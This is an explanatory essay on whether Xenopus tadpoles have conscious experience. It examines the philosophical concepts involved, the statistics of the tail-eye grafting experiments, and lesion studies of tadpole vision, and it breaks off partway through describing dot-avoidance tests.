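# Judging whether a tadpole has experience: what behavioural tests can and cannot show

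## What does it mean to ask whether a tadpole has experience?

Biologists use the tadpole of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, to study how nervous systems grow. It is also a good test case for the study of which animals besides humans have experiences and what those experiences are like. In 2013 Douglas Blackiston and Michael Levin, biologists at Tufts University, described tadpoles that had lost both natural eyes and had an eye from another embryo grafted onto the rear of the body. No nerve from the grafted eye reached the brain, but some of the tadpoles still learned to swim away from red light after the experimenters paired it with mild electric shocks.

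Whether such a tadpole sees the red light depends on what "sees" means. The university's press office seems to have wavered over the word: the subtitle of Tufts University's *Ectopic Eyes Function Without Connection to Brain* (2013) has "see" in quotation marks, and a heading further down the page drops them. Someone who says that a tadpole sees could be making any of four claims:

- Part of its body responds to light.
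- Its behaviour depends on light. This is detection, and it may or may not involve any experience of the light.
- It has image-forming vision, meaning that it resolves where light comes from well enough to register shape, pattern or movement.
- It sees consciously, meaning that an experience of the thing seen accompanies its visual processing.

Learning to avoid red light is good evidence that a tadpole has light-sensitive tissue and can detect light. Image-forming vision needs a separate test, because an animal can tell red from blue without forming an image. Whether the tadpole sees consciously is a further question, because an animal or a machine could do all of this without conscious experience.

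Science News (2015) reported that octopus skin contains photoreceptors that detect light and cue colour changes, even though the animal also has a pair of camera-like eyes. Discovering these receptors helps explain how an octopus changes colour, but it does not show whether its skin has visual experience.

The larva of the sea squirt *Ciona* has only 177 cells in its nervous system, according to *Photobehaviours guided by simple photoreceptor systems*. It swims away from light and also swims in a burst when the light suddenly dims. Biologists have traced much of the wiring. Light on certain photoreceptors suppresses a circuit that senses gravity. When the light dims, the suppression lifts, and the larva turns and swims upward. The larva might have experience, but we can explain this behaviour from receptor to tail muscle without assuming that it does.

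The equipment that trained the tadpoles illustrates why image-forming vision does not by itself establish experience. Blackiston, Vien and Levin (2017), in *Serotonergic stimulation induces nerve growth and promotes visual learning*, filmed each animal from below while software tracked its position and switched on a 1.2-milliamp current whenever it entered red light. *A Second-Generation Device for Automated Training and Quantitative Behavior Analyses* gives the sampling rate as ten positions a second. The device therefore resolves an image, finds the animal in it and acts on the result. Hardly anyone thinks that the device has an experience of the tadpole, and anyone who does must have some reason besides its optics. Blindsight is a human example, in which some people with damage to the primary visual cortex can locate objects that they deny seeing.

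### Experience, sentience and access

Philosophers call experience in this sense phenomenal consciousness. An animal has it if there is something it is like for that animal to be in some state, a phrase from Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay on bats. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* notes that many writers use the word for experience of any kind. The difference matters for the tail-eye tadpoles because their training involved both a light and a shock. A tadpole might feel the shock as unpleasant but have no visual experience of the light, or it might have some dim visual experience and find nothing unpleasant.

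Experience also differs from the availability of information. Suppose the signal from the tail eye combines with a memory of the shock and changes where the tadpole swims, so that information about the light guides its action. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block coined the term "access consciousness" to describe mental representations that are available for reasoning and the rational control of action. It does not require speech, but a simple reflex would not qualify. It is debatable whether a tadpole's learned avoidance does. Even if it did, one could still ask whether any experience came with it.

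Evidence of access can still be useful evidence of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the two to fever and influenza. Either can occur without the other, but fever is still evidence of influenza. Most behavioural tests of consciousness rely on a link of this kind. They measure what an animal can do with information, so their value depends on how closely that ability is correlated with experience.

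Some disagreements about animals come down to which of these concepts a writer means. In *How Should We Study Animal Consciousness Scientifically?* (2022), a set of short statements by Birch, Broom and colleagues, whose views differ widely, the animal welfare scientist Donald Broom defines a conscious individual as one that can perceive and respond to sensory stimuli. He reserves "aware" for more complex cases. By his definition, a tadpole that avoids red light is conscious, and the sea-squirt larva seems to be too. This is a legitimate use of the word, but it turns the question into one about detection, which the red-light experiment has already answered.

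The question about experience may also have no definite answer. François Kammerer, a philosopher in the same collection, thinks there is a decent chance that the concept of consciousness fails to pick out any real division in nature. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, argues that experience evolved by tiny steps, so that some animals are borderline cases. Birch (2021) discusses this view in *The hatching of consciousness*, a review of books by Godfrey-Smith and the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux. He suspects that a materialist has to accept it, but he cannot make sense of a creature for which there is no definite fact about whether it feels. A tadpole is a plausible borderline case because its brain is still developing. If it is one, a yes-or-no test would misdescribe it.

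### What report does in research on people

When researchers study people, they connect their measurements to experience through report, which is any spoken or trained response by which a subject indicates whether it experienced a stimulus. LeDoux (2019), in *The Tricky Problem with Other Minds*, explains the standard procedure. An experimenter flashes a picture very briefly, then shows a longer-lasting image called a mask. Viewers say they saw nothing, but their sweating, pupils or choice of button can show that the brain processed the picture. In other trials, the experimenter lets people see the picture consciously, and they can say what it was. By comparing the two conditions, the experimenter learns what changes when a person consciously sees something.

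Researchers could not sort the trials without reports. LeDoux calls verbal report the "gold standard" because people can give a sincere, intentional report only about things they are aware of.

Verbal report is a fallible standard, and some of the best evidence of that comes from LeDoux's own work. As a graduate student in the 1970s, he studied split-brain patients with Michael Gazzaniga. In *How does the non-conscious become conscious?*, LeDoux recalls how they prompted a patient's right hemisphere, which could not speak, to produce an action such as standing up or laughing. They then asked the patient, whose left hemisphere controlled speech, why he had done it. Unaware of the real cause, he answered without hesitation that he needed to stretch, or that the experimenters were funny. His mistake was about the reason for an action, so it does not show that people are often wrong about whether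 they saw a flash. But reports of seeing have other weaknesses. A cautious person may answer "no" to a faint glimmer, and memory can alter an experience before anyone asks about it.

A subtler difficulty is that reporting a stimulus itself requires brain activity. In the imaging studies that LeDoux describes, the visual cortex is active whether or not people can report a stimulus, while parts of the prefrontal cortex become active only when they can. He thinks this extra activity is part of what makes the perception conscious, but defenders of rival theories think it is part of preparing an answer. Because the experimenters sorted the trials by whether people could report the stimulus, comparing the two groups of trials cannot by itself settle who is right.

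Many humans cannot report their experiences either. Infants have no words, and some patients with severe brain damage give no voluntary response at all. *How Should We Study Animal Consciousness Scientifically?* makes this comparison in its introduction, and *Next frontiers in consciousness research* describes a June 2023 meeting that grouped non-human animals, fetuses, infants and machines under a single question about "nonverbal agents". Anyone who rules out all non-verbal evidence on principle must also rule it out for newborns. The tadpole is still a harder case than the infant, which has a human brain and will probably grow up to describe its experiences. Extending conclusions from human adults to a tadpole, which grows into a frog, therefore requires a larger inference.

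### Can the science proceed without speech?

People do a great deal non-consciously, including things that look clever. LeDoux therefore argues that an animal's behaviour, however complex, is weak evidence of experience unless the experimenter has excluded non-conscious control. In people, the experimenter can do that by comparing verbal and non-verbal responses, but animals give only non-verbal ones. LeDoux's conclusion is about what particular experiments support, and he says explicitly that he is not denying that animals have experience. However, Birch quotes him as assuming that "behaviour is controlled nonconsciously until proven otherwise".

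Marian Stamp Dawkins, a biologist who helped found the study of animal welfare, has similar doubts. In *Animal welfare with and without consciousness* (2017), she points out that humans can often produce the same action in several ways, only some of which involve conscious experience, and that differences in brain circuitry make analogies with other animals even harder. *Who needs consciousness?* (2001) compares the problem to crossing a river, with physiology and behaviour on the near bank, on firm scientific ground, and only shaky bridges and stepping stones leading across. In *Who is Conscious?* (2026), she writes that she returned to the subject out of annoyance that people now talk about animal feelings with more certainty than the evidence justifies. She adds that questioning the evidence does not mean believing that animals are unconscious.

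Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, thinks that LeDoux gives up "much too easily". He borrows a comparison from Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne, who liken using verbal report to study consciousness to judging a liquid's temperature by hand. People had to start that way, but later they made thermometers. The equivalent of a thermometer would be a set of markers, features of behaviour or of the brain whose presence raises the probability of experience. Researchers would first use verbal reports to help find markers in people. If many of these markers turned out to occur together, Birch argues, it would be dogmatic to always trust report over all the other markers.

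The privacy of experience may prevent anyone from knowing what a bat's experience is like, but it does not follow that nobody can find out whether the bat has any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this conclusion also requires the premise that consciousness explains no behaviour except talk. If experience affects how an animal learns or chooses, then its presence could be the best explanation of what the animal does, and people come to believe in one another's minds by roughly the same reasoning.

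The thermometer comparison is imperfect because a tadpole can't report what it experiences. People can check a thermometer against a hand in lukewarm water, and then against another thermometer at temperatures no hand could bear. Researchers can likewise check a marker of experience against what people report, but to apply it to a tadpole's very different brain, they have to rely on theory or on the marker's agreement with other markers. There is no consensus on which markers to use, as Birch acknowledges. In 2021 he also wrote that researchers had some idea how to distinguish conscious from unconscious vision in humans and other primates under laboratory conditions, but no idea how to do so in other animals.

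Both men want experiments that separate conscious from unconscious processing, but they disagree about whether this can ever be done without words. Andrew Crump, another contributor to the 2022 collection, suggests that an animal could touch a screen to indicate whether a stimulus was present, which would give the experimenter two kinds of non-verbal response to compare. LeDoux's argument does not show that this approach must fail, so it is no reason to stop looking, though it is a good reason to doubt that a tadpole's avoidance of red light, taken alone, reveals anything about experience. Matthias Michel, a philosopher in the same collection, recommends beginning with humans, because researchers cannot tell which behaviours of a fish or an insect indicate a conscious mind until they know what unconscious minds can do.

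### The animal

Biologists describe how far a *Xenopus* embryo or tadpole has developed using Pieter Nieuwkoop and Jacob Faber's numbered stages, which run from the fertilised egg at stage 1 to the young frog at stage 66. The stages are based on anatomy rather than time since fertilisation because warmth speeds development. *Assessing circuit function in the developing Xenopus tadpole* (Hayes, Liu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on stages 46 to 49, when the animal swims freely and has a range of visual behaviours.

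| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| 24 | Blackiston and colleagues graft eye tissue onto the embryo |
| 34 | They remove the embryo's own developing eyes |
| 37/38 | In a normal animal, nerve fibres from the retina reach the midbrain |
| 43/44 | The retina matures |
| 46–49 | The period on which Hayes and colleagues concentrate |
| 48–49 | Blackiston and colleagues train the animals with light and shock |

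The optic tectum, the tegmentum and the spinal cord matter most for the experiments on tadpole vision. The optic tectum, the roof of the midbrain, is the main visual centre of fish and amphibians, and its counterpart in mammals is the superior colliculus. The tectum combines signals from the eyes with signals about touch, balance and water movement, and it starts the tadpole's escape from approaching objects. The tegmentum, the floor of the midbrain, receives its own nerve fibres from the retina and helps the animal keep its eyes and body steady when the scene moves. The spinal cord runs down the trunk and contains the circuits that generate swimming. Its position makes it important for an eye on the tail.

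The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain. In mammals, most of it develops into the cortex, including the primary visual cortex. A tadpole has a pallium but nothing with the layered structure of a mammal's neocortex, which is why comparisons with blindsight come up so often. According to Victor Lamme, a neuroscientist who also wrote for the 2022 collection, conscious vision in people requires an intact pathway through the primary visual cortex, and blindsight depends on a bypass through the colliculus. The tadpole's main visual pathway runs through the tectum, which is called the colliculus in mammals. Lamme asks whether some animals might go through life as blindsight patients do. However, the tectum of an animal that never had a visual cortex may do more than a human colliculus does.

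A tadpole is simpler than the animals usually discussed in arguments about consciousness. It is very young, its brain is small and unfinished, and it does far fewer things than an octopus or a crow. But it is much more complex than the simplest living things that respond to light. Warnowiids, which are single cells with no nervous system, have a lens-like part that evolved from mitochondria and a light-sensitive layer derived from a captured chloroplast. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has fewer than 400 neurons. It steers towards a smell by sweeping its head from side to side and registering whether the smell gets stronger, which requires it to distinguish changes it causes from changes in the world. Birch finds it easy to imagine all of that happening without experience.

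The *Xenopus* tadpole is a vertebrate, with a forebrain, midbrain, hindbrain and spinal cord laid out on the same plan as a human's. Hayes and colleagues describe the core processes of its neural development as conserved across vertebrates, including primates. Published opinion on which animals have experience has mostly passed over amphibians. The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness of 2012 does not mention them, though it says that all mammals and birds, and "many other creatures", including octopuses, have brains complex enough to support conscious experience. LeDoux does not mention them either, but allows that a simple form of experience might exist in other primates, possibly in other mammals and maybe in birds.

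## What did the experiments on tadpoles with eyes on their tails show?

Blackiston and Levin wanted to know whether an animal could use an eye that had grown in the wrong place. In their 2013 experiment, they marked the donor embryos' cells with fluorescent proteins before grafting the eyes, so that they could distinguish the grafted eye's nerve fibres from the tadpole's own under a microscope.

Popular Science's *Scientists Put A Working Eyeball On A Tadpole's Tail* reports that no fibres grew out of the eye in about half of the animals. In about a quarter, the fibres ended up in the stomach, and in the remaining 31 tadpoles they reached the spinal cord but not the brain.

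Press accounts give different totals. Live Science's *Whoa! Mutant Tadpoles Sprout Eyeballs on Their Tails* reports 134 tadpoles, while Popular Science reports grafts on more than 200 embryos. Both may be right. Thirty-one is about a quarter of 134 but only 15% of 200, so Blackiston and Levin probably went on to examine 134 animals.

### The colour test

The experimenters tested whether the grafted eyes worked by training the tadpoles to avoid red light. Blackiston and colleagues describe the full procedure in their 2017 paper. Each tadpole swam alone in a dish six centimetres wide, lit from above.

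1. For 30 minutes, half of the dish is red and half is blue, and there are no shocks. This measures any preference the tadpole already has. The colours swap sides after 15 minutes, so a tadpole that never moves scores 50%.
2. For the next 20 minutes, the tadpole gets the 1.2-milliamp shock whenever it is in the red half. The current comes in pulses of a tenth of a second, with gaps of three tenths, until the animal leaves. The colours swap every five minutes.
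3. The tadpole rests for 90 minutes in a dish that is entirely blue.
4. For five minutes, the dish is half red and half blue again, without shocks. This is the probe, and only the probes count towards the score.

Steps 2 to 4 run six times, so the procedure takes 12 hours. A tadpole counts as having "learned" if it spends no more than 30% of its time in red (four and a half minutes out of fifteen), averaged over the last three probes.

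The probe has to be free of shocks because a tadpole can escape a shock without seeing, by swimming until the shock stops. *A Second-Generation Device for Automated Training and Quantitative Behavior Analyses* reports that when the Tufts group first tried the method on tadpoles with normal eyes, every animal left the red half within the first 30 seconds of training. The group also had to move the colours. When the lights stayed where they were, tadpoles settled in the safe half and received few further shocks, so they did not learn to avoid red and at most learned to keep still.

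Failing this test is poor evidence that a tadpole cannot see. About a quarter of the tadpoles with normal eyes failed it in 2017. In their 2026 review, Hayes and colleagues note that tadpoles do not learn to any useful degree at stage 47, one stage younger than those the Tufts group usually trains, or after six hours without food. Hungry tadpoles tend to circle the dish, presumably looking for food, and keep circling whether or not they get shocks.

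Passing is more informative, but there are several complications, one of which is that the cut-off varies between studies. *HCN2 Channel-Induced Rescue of Brain Teratogenesis via Local and Long-Range Bioelectric Repair*, a study of tadpoles with malformed brains, used almost the same procedure but counted a tadpole as a learner if it spent less than 40% of its time in red. A tadpole that averages 35% would pass by this standard but fail by the other, so success rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

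It is also unclear how long the learning lasts. It survives a 90-minute rest, but Hayes and colleagues found no data on long-term memory. In one experiment they describe, researchers gave trained tadpoles a series of shock-free tests. The avoidance faded at the same rate whether the tests were 90 or 180 minutes apart, which suggests that the repeated testing caused the fading and the passage of time had little effect.

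The tadpoles may also have told the lights apart by brightness rather than colour. In the first trials, the red light was dim and the blue light was bright, because tadpoles learned better when the two halves differed in both respects. An animal could pass that version by avoiding the darker side. For the 2017 experiment, Blackiston and colleagues chose colours that the tadpole's cones should be able to detect, but they do not report matching the brightness of the two as a tadpole would perceive it. "Colour learning" may therefore overstate what the tadpoles did, since an animal could distinguish the lights with a single type of receptor that responds more strongly to blue than to red.

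The training did not work when the colours were reversed: tadpoles shocked in blue light and left alone in red did not learn appreciably. Hayes and colleagues suggest that individual tadpoles may differ in their initial colour preference. Another possibility is that shocks drive tadpoles towards blue light regardless of which colour the shocks were paired with. Tadpoles would then appear to learn when red was the punished colour but not when blue was.

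A yoked control could tell these explanations apart. The experimenter pairs two tadpoles and shocks the second whenever the first triggers a shock, so the second gets the same shocks with no consistent link to colour. The Tufts device can do this, but none of the five groups in the 2017 colour test was yoked. If shocks simply drive tadpoles towards blue, the grafted eyes still work, since the animal must tell blue from red to go there, but it may not have learned that red predicts a shock.

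### Seven learners

By Popular Science's count, seven of the tadpoles with grafted eyes learned in 2013, and six of them were among the 31 whose nerve fibres had reached the spinal cord. Six out of 31 is the "just over 19 percent" in Tufts University's press release. Tadpoles with no eyes did not learn, and neither did tadpoles that received no shocks. The no-shock control matters because the tadpoles spent their rest periods in blue light and might have come to prefer it through familiarity alone.

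MIT Technology Review's *Scientists Create Tadpoles That See from Their Tails* (2013) gave the 19% figure without its context, reporting that "about 20 percent of the engineered animals" could use their new eyes. If there were 134 engineered animals, the correct figure is about 5%.

The 5% of tadpoles with grafted eyes that passed, seven of 134, could have done so by luck. In the 2017 experiment, one in 20 tadpoles with no eyes met the criterion for learning, presumably by luck. At that rate, about seven of 134 would pass even if none of the grafts worked.

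But if the learners had succeeded by luck, we would not expect them to be concentrated among the tadpoles whose grafted eyes were connected to the spine. If the total was 134 and the nerve fibres made no difference, the probability that at least six of the seven learners would be among those 31 animals is about 1 in 1,700. This is the 2013 experiment's best evidence that the grafted eyes did something, and it is much more persuasive than the success rate alone.

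The seventh tadpole that learned is harder to explain. Live Science's *A Tale of Wonky Eyes* leaves it out, counting six tadpoles that "could see well", all with nerves running into the spine. The seventh may have passed by luck, or its graft may have had fibres too fine to see under the microscope.

The experimenters did not control which grafts connected to the spinal cord, so the tadpoles whose grafts connected well might also have been healthier or more active than the others. A better test would be to make the nerves grow and check whether the tadpoles then learned.

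### Making the nerves grow

Blackiston, Vien and Levin tried this in 2017 with zolmitriptan, a migraine drug that activates certain serotonin receptors. Earlier work had suggested that serotonin promotes nerve growth from grafted eyes. After the surgery, the experimenters kept the tadpoles in water containing the drug until stage 46.

In 40% of 38 treated animals, fibres from the grafted eye spread throughout the trunk and the lower fin. The first fibres appeared four days after surgery. The drug did not seem to disturb the rest of the nervous system. The tadpole's own sensory and motor nerves looked normal, and when the experimenters grafted an eye into its usual place in the head, its fibres went to the optic tectum as usual, with or without the drug. The experimenters also searched the brains of 20 tadpoles with eyes near the tail and found no fibres from the graft.

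They then gave the tadpoles the colour test and a new test of whether the animals would follow a moving pattern. The table shows the percentage of each group that succeeded, with the number of animals in brackets.

| Group | Learned to avoid red | Followed the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Normal eyes | 76% (50) | 80% (34) |
| No eyes | 5% (20 or 32) | 38% (25) |
| Grafted eye, no drug | 11% (43) | 32% (28) |
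| Grafted eye, with drug | 33% (24) | 57% (23) |

In the pattern test, three to five tadpoles swam in a dish on a computer monitor, which displayed clusters of triangles moving around the edge at about the speed of a swimming tadpole. After 15 minutes, the experimenters noted which way each animal was swimming. They then reversed the pattern and did the same again. Tadpoles with normal eyes tended to swim in the same direction as the triangles, possibly because they took them for other tadpoles. The experimenters did not count an animal as following if it was motionless, crossing the middle or bumping into a neighbour, which is why tadpoles without eyes scored below 50%.

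Among tadpoles with normal eyes, those raised in zolmitriptan were less likely to learn to avoid red than those raised without it, so the drug did not improve learning in general. This makes it more likely that the drug helped the grafted tadpoles through its effect on their nerves.

The behavioural tests did not include tadpoles that received zolmitriptan but had no eyes, natural or grafted. That group matters because tadpoles without eyes may still be sensitive to light. *Albino Xenopus laevis tadpoles prefer dark environments compared to wild type* cites the 2013 experiment as evidence that tadpoles can respond to a change in wavelength without eyes. If zolmitriptan heightened sensitivity to light elsewhere in the body, the treated animals could have improved without using the graft.

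The untreated grafts are also puzzling. In 2017, fewer than 5% of them sent visible fibres into the tadpole's body, compared with about half in 2013. Blackiston and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, but they may have used a stricter definition the second time. At the 2017 rate, only about two of the 43 untreated animals in the colour test should have had visible fibres, yet about five learned. Some of these probably passed by chance, as the blind tadpole did.

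### Do the statistics hold up?

Blackiston and colleagues compared their groups with a z-test, which divides the difference between two success rates by the amount that difference would typically vary by chance. Each z value corresponds to a p value, the probability of getting a difference at least that large if the groups were really alike. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

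The p values in the paper are one-sided, so they count only differences in one direction and are half as large as two-sided values, which count differences in either direction. One-sided tests are defensible when the experimenters have committed to a prediction in advance, but the paper's methods section does not mention such a commitment or that the tests were one-sided.

In the colour test, comparing tadpoles that had treated grafts with tadpoles that had no eyes gave a z of 2.30 and a one-sided p of 0.011. The two-sided p is 0.021, which is still below 0.05. The paper also specifies a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold in proportion to the number of comparisons. For the three comparisons reported in the colour test, the threshold would be about 0.017, which only the one-sided p meets.

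The published numbers of animals are also inconsistent. The paper's text gives 20 tadpoles without eyes, while the figure legend gives 32. The reported z values match 20. But the Allen Institute's press release, *eyes on tadpole tails may revolutionize regenerative medicine*, gives success rates of 3% for blind tadpoles and 29% for treated ones, which fit one animal in 32 and seven in 24. The figure legend, however, gives eight learners among the 24 treated tadpoles.

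The treated tadpoles probably did outperform the blind ones, whichever version is correct. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better than a z-test, gives a two-sided p of about 0.03 for one in 20 against eight in 24, and about 0.02 for one in 32 against seven in 24.

The evidence that the drug itself caused the improvement is a little weaker. According to the abstract, treated animals did better than animals with untreated grafts, but the paper reports no direct test of this for colour learning. If the 11% is five animals out of 43, Fisher's test gives a p of about 0.05.

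The evidence from the pattern test is weaker. Blackiston and colleagues write that the treated tadpoles did significantly better than "blinded animals" (z = 1.75, p = 0.040), but that p-value is one-sided. The two-sided value is 0.08, which is not significant by the usual standard. The reported z also appears to come from a comparison with tadpoles that had untreated grafts, not with tadpoles that had no eyes, as a reader would assume. The published percentages give a z of 1.75 for the first comparison but only about 1.3 for the second, or a two-sided p of about 0.2.

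The paper also reports a highly significant result for all the groups together (p < 0.001), but most of that effect comes from the tadpoles with normal eyes, which did far better than the rest. The differences among the three groups without normal eyes could easily be due to chance (p is again about 0.2).

Even these figures may make the result look stronger than it is, because they treat every tadpole as an independent observation. The tadpoles swam in groups of three to five, so the 23 treated animals occupied between five and seven dishes. *Xenopus* tadpoles line up with their neighbours, and Hayes and colleagues note that they do so even in the dark, partly by sensing movements of the water. One tadpole that followed the triangles could have led several others that saw nothing. Counting dishes instead would be safer, but with so few of them the experiment could detect only a very large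 effect.

The grafted eyes may still be able to form images. They had lenses and the normal structure of an eye, and 57% may be a real improvement on 38%, but the experiment was too small to establish this. Even if the improvement is real, following a moving pattern can be a reflex.

### Could the tadpoles see?

"Remarkably, tadpoles can see via posterior eyes," Blackiston and colleagues write in their discussion. They treat following the pattern as the mark of "true vision", so by "see" they evidently mean image-forming vision, for which the evidence is weak. The evidence that the tadpoles detected light is considerably better. Two experiments support it, and in the first, the learners were concentrated among the animals whose grafts had connected to the spinal cord. Science News' *Tadpoles with eyes in their tails see the light* describes the result more carefully in its text than in its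 headline, as an ability to distinguish blue light from red.

Nobody knows what route the signal takes. The fluorescent marker reveals fibres that grow from the graft, so it would not reveal whether those fibres pass a signal to spinal neurons that relay it to the brain. Blackiston and colleagues think that something like this may happen, or that the graft may act through other senses, such as those in the skin. Blackiston was more definite in the 2013 press release, saying that the brain "recognized visual data" from the eyes. Popular Science suggested instead that the spinal cord might be doing some of the brain's work. The behaviour is compatible with both accounts, and neither experiment recorded activity in the brain or the spinal cord.

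Levin has wondered how a brain could tell that signals arriving from near the gut are visual. He compares the problem to a computer network, where each packet of data has a header identifying its source and type, and considers it an open question whether signals from the eye carry anything similar. But a tadpole does not need to solve this problem to pass the colour test. If the fibres fire more in blue light than in red, and shocks come only when they fire less, the tadpole can use the reduced firing as a warning, whether its nervous system treats the signal as light, as a touch on the tail or as nothing in particular.

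The 2017 paper compares the tadpoles to blind people who use sensory substitution devices, which turn a camera's picture into a pattern of vibrations or weak currents on the skin or tongue. Some users learn to intercept a ball as it rolls off a surface, and brain scans show activity in areas that normally process vision. This is a good reason to think that a nervous system can use visual information from an unusual place. It is weaker evidence about what a tadpole experiences. Researchers know that the device gives people something like vision because the users report forming images, and the tadpole experiments have no equivalent report.

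The tadpoles' learning does not show that they had visual experiences, since monkeys can learn from stimuli in a part of the visual field where they appear to be blind. It is also uncertain whether the shocks hurt. Blackiston and colleagues used the weakest current that changed the tadpoles' behaviour, and such a change does not establish that the tadpoles felt pain.

Other researchers have used the colour test to study learning and brain development, but Hayes and colleagues' review of that work describes no independent repeat of the tail-eye experiments. A repeat could improve on the originals with fairly little extra work by adding yoked tadpoles and a group given the drug but no eyes, and by testing one animal per dish with the moving pattern. Finding the route of the signal would be harder. Blackiston and colleagues propose imaging neural activity throughout the tadpole's body while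 it behaves, which could show whether light on the tail eye affects the brain and, if so, whether the activity reaches the optic tectum.

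## How much can a tadpole do with light without its main visual centre, or without eyes?

The eyeless tadpole that passed the 2017 colour test probably did so by chance, but it may still have been able to sense light. *Xenopus* tadpoles have at least two kinds of light receptor outside their eyes, and possibly a third in their skin.

### Light sensing outside the eyes

The pineal organ is a small light-sensitive structure on top of the brain. Hayes and colleagues report that its receptors respond to changes in brightness and wavelength, and that these responses can start a tadpole swimming without input from the eyes. The organ is functional by stage 43, well before the age at which the Tufts group trained its animals. It also releases the hormone melatonin in the dark and influences skin colour.

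The skin may also detect light. Amphibians have photoreceptors in their skin, and *Xenopus* tadpoles adjust their pigment to their background, but it is unclear whether these receptors influence where a tadpole swims.

Some light receptors are inside the brain. Currie, Doherty and Sillar (2016), in *Deep-brain photoreception links luminance detection to motor output in Xenopus frog tadpoles*, removed the nervous systems of older tadpoles (stages 53 to 62), without the eyes or pineal, and kept them alive in a bath. The isolated nervous system can still produce the commands for swimming, which electrodes on the motor nerves record as bursts of activity that alternate between left and right and travel from head to tail. In 23 of these preparations, this pattern was present 9.4% of the time in the light and 1.4% in the dark.

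Ultraviolet light produced the effect, but the blue, green and red lights that the experimenters tried did not, even though the blue was much brighter by their light meter. The response disappeared when they cut away the diencephalon, the region just in front of the midbrain, where they also found neurons containing an ultraviolet-sensitive protein. Light on the spinal cord alone had no effect at any wavelength.

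Given these two negative results, the deep-brain receptors probably did not help tadpoles in the tail-eye experiments tell red from blue, and the spinal cord probably does not respond to light directly. However, Currie and colleagues used older animals and measured only swimming, so they could have missed a receptor that affected learning without triggering movement.

The pineal is a more serious worry because the Tufts group lit the dish from above, so a tadpole crossing from blue to red would have had a different colour falling on the top of its head. In principle, a tadpole could solve the task with that information alone. The experiment therefore needed tadpoles with no eyes. About 5% of them succeeded in the colour test, which is the success rate to expect from the pineal, the skin, the deep brain and luck combined. Without that group, nobody could tell whether a success rate of 33%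 had anything to do with the grafted eyes.

Zolmitriptan complicates the comparison because it acts on serotonin receptors, and serotonin affects how tadpoles respond to light. Hunt, Bruno and Pratt (2020), in *An Innate Color Preference Displayed by Xenopus Tadpoles Is Persistent*, gave tadpoles trazodone, an antidepressant that increases serotonin signalling, and put them in a dish that was one quarter green and three quarters white. Untreated tadpoles spent 33% of their time in the green quarter, but those given the higher dose spent 14%. When the rest of the dish was black, the same dose raised the time in green from 40% to 53%. In both cases, a day's exposure to the drug was enough to shift tadpoles towards the brighter area.

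A lasting effect of this sort could have made the treated tadpoles at Tufts favour one side of the dish without using their grafts. It probably does not explain the whole result, since the experimenters stopped the drug before training began, but it is another reason to test a group of eyeless tadpoles given the drug.

### Taking away one organ at a time

In *Albino Xenopus laevis tadpoles prefer dark environments compared to wild type*, a Stanford undergraduate class tested 27 albino and 27 normally pigmented tadpoles. Each animal spent three minutes in a dish above a light pad, with half the floor blacked out. The students then rotated the dark half to the other side and watched for another three minutes. The albinos spent more time in the dark than the pigmented animals, which showed no preference.

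Four days later, the experimenter cut the optic nerves of some of the tadpoles, removed the pineal from others, and gave the rest a sham operation, a poke in the flank. The albinos still spent more time in the dark, and the type of operation made no significant difference.

No tadpole lost the use of both its eyes and its pineal, so the preference may still depend on these organs, with either able to make up for the loss of the other. The class also did not check that cutting the nerves had blinded the animals. If they divided the albinos evenly, there were only about nine per operation, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The experiment makes it likely that an albino tadpole has more than one way of finding the dark, but does not show what those ways are.

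### Which behaviours need the tectum?

Researchers have damaged either the tectum or the tegmentum and watched what the animal could still do, to find out which behaviours depend on each.

| Behaviour | After damage to the tectum | After damage to the tegmentum |
|---|---|---|
| Following moving stripes | Survives | Survives, according to preliminary data |
| Spending more time in green | Survives | Disappears |
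| Avoiding a moving dot | Severely impaired | Not reported |

To test stripe-following, researchers put tadpoles in a clear container above a screen on which stripes drift to one side. After 30 seconds, they count how many tadpoles are on that side, and usually well over half are. If they hold a tadpole still, its eyes follow the stripes instead, drifting with them and then flicking back. Tadpoles swim after the stripes equally well at every stage from 44 to 49, and removing the tectum does not affect this.

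Researchers do not fully agree on which brain area a tadpole needs to follow stripes. Hayes and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the basal optic nucleus, the part of the tegmentum that receives fibres from the retina, but Hunt and colleagues mention preliminary data in which tadpoles with a damaged tegmentum followed stripes normally. Both could be right. In one species of frog, cutting the fibres to the basal optic region stopped the animals from following vertical movement but not horizontal movement, so a neighbouring area may control the response to horizontal movement in tadpoles as well.

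Hunt and colleagues tested tadpoles' preference for green by putting ten at a time in a dish with one green quarter and counting, every minute, how many were in that quarter. By chance, 25% would be there. Normal tadpoles averaged 33.5%, and tadpoles raised in total darkness were not significantly different, so they do not have to learn the preference. Tadpoles with a damaged tectum averaged 32.1%, while those with a damaged tegmentum averaged 26.2%, which is indistinguishable from chance.

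The tadpoles did not enter the green quarter significantly more often than a white one, but they slowed down inside it, from about 13 millimetres a second to about 9. A tadpole that wanders evenly around the dish and only slows down by that amount in green will spend 33% of its time there, almost exactly what Hunt and colleagues observed. This calculation may slightly overstate the match, since they measured speed in the trials where the preference was strongest. So "preference" here describes where the tadpoles spend their time, and need not mean that a tadpole compares green with white and picks one.

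A weakness of the tegmentum result is that the damaged animals swam slowly everywhere. Hunt and colleagues found that normal tadpoles also swim slowly in a plain white dish, at about 8 millimetres a second compared with 6 or 7 for the damaged ones. They suggest that the damaged animals may not have registered the coloured pattern. But the injury may also have cut fibres that control swimming, and an animal that already swims slowly cannot slow down as much in green.

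Avoiding a moving dot is different. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Visual Avoidance in Xenopus Tadpoles*, introduced the test, which now has three versions:

- Four tadpoles swim above a screen with moving dots under one half and stationary dots under the other. After 30 seconds the experimenter counts how many are on the stationary side.
- One tadpole swims among randomly moving dots. The experimenter scores the first ten times that a dot crosses its path, and counts an abrupt change of course, usually within half a second, as avoidance.
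- Every 30 seconds a dot sets off from the centre of the dish on a collision course with the tadpole.

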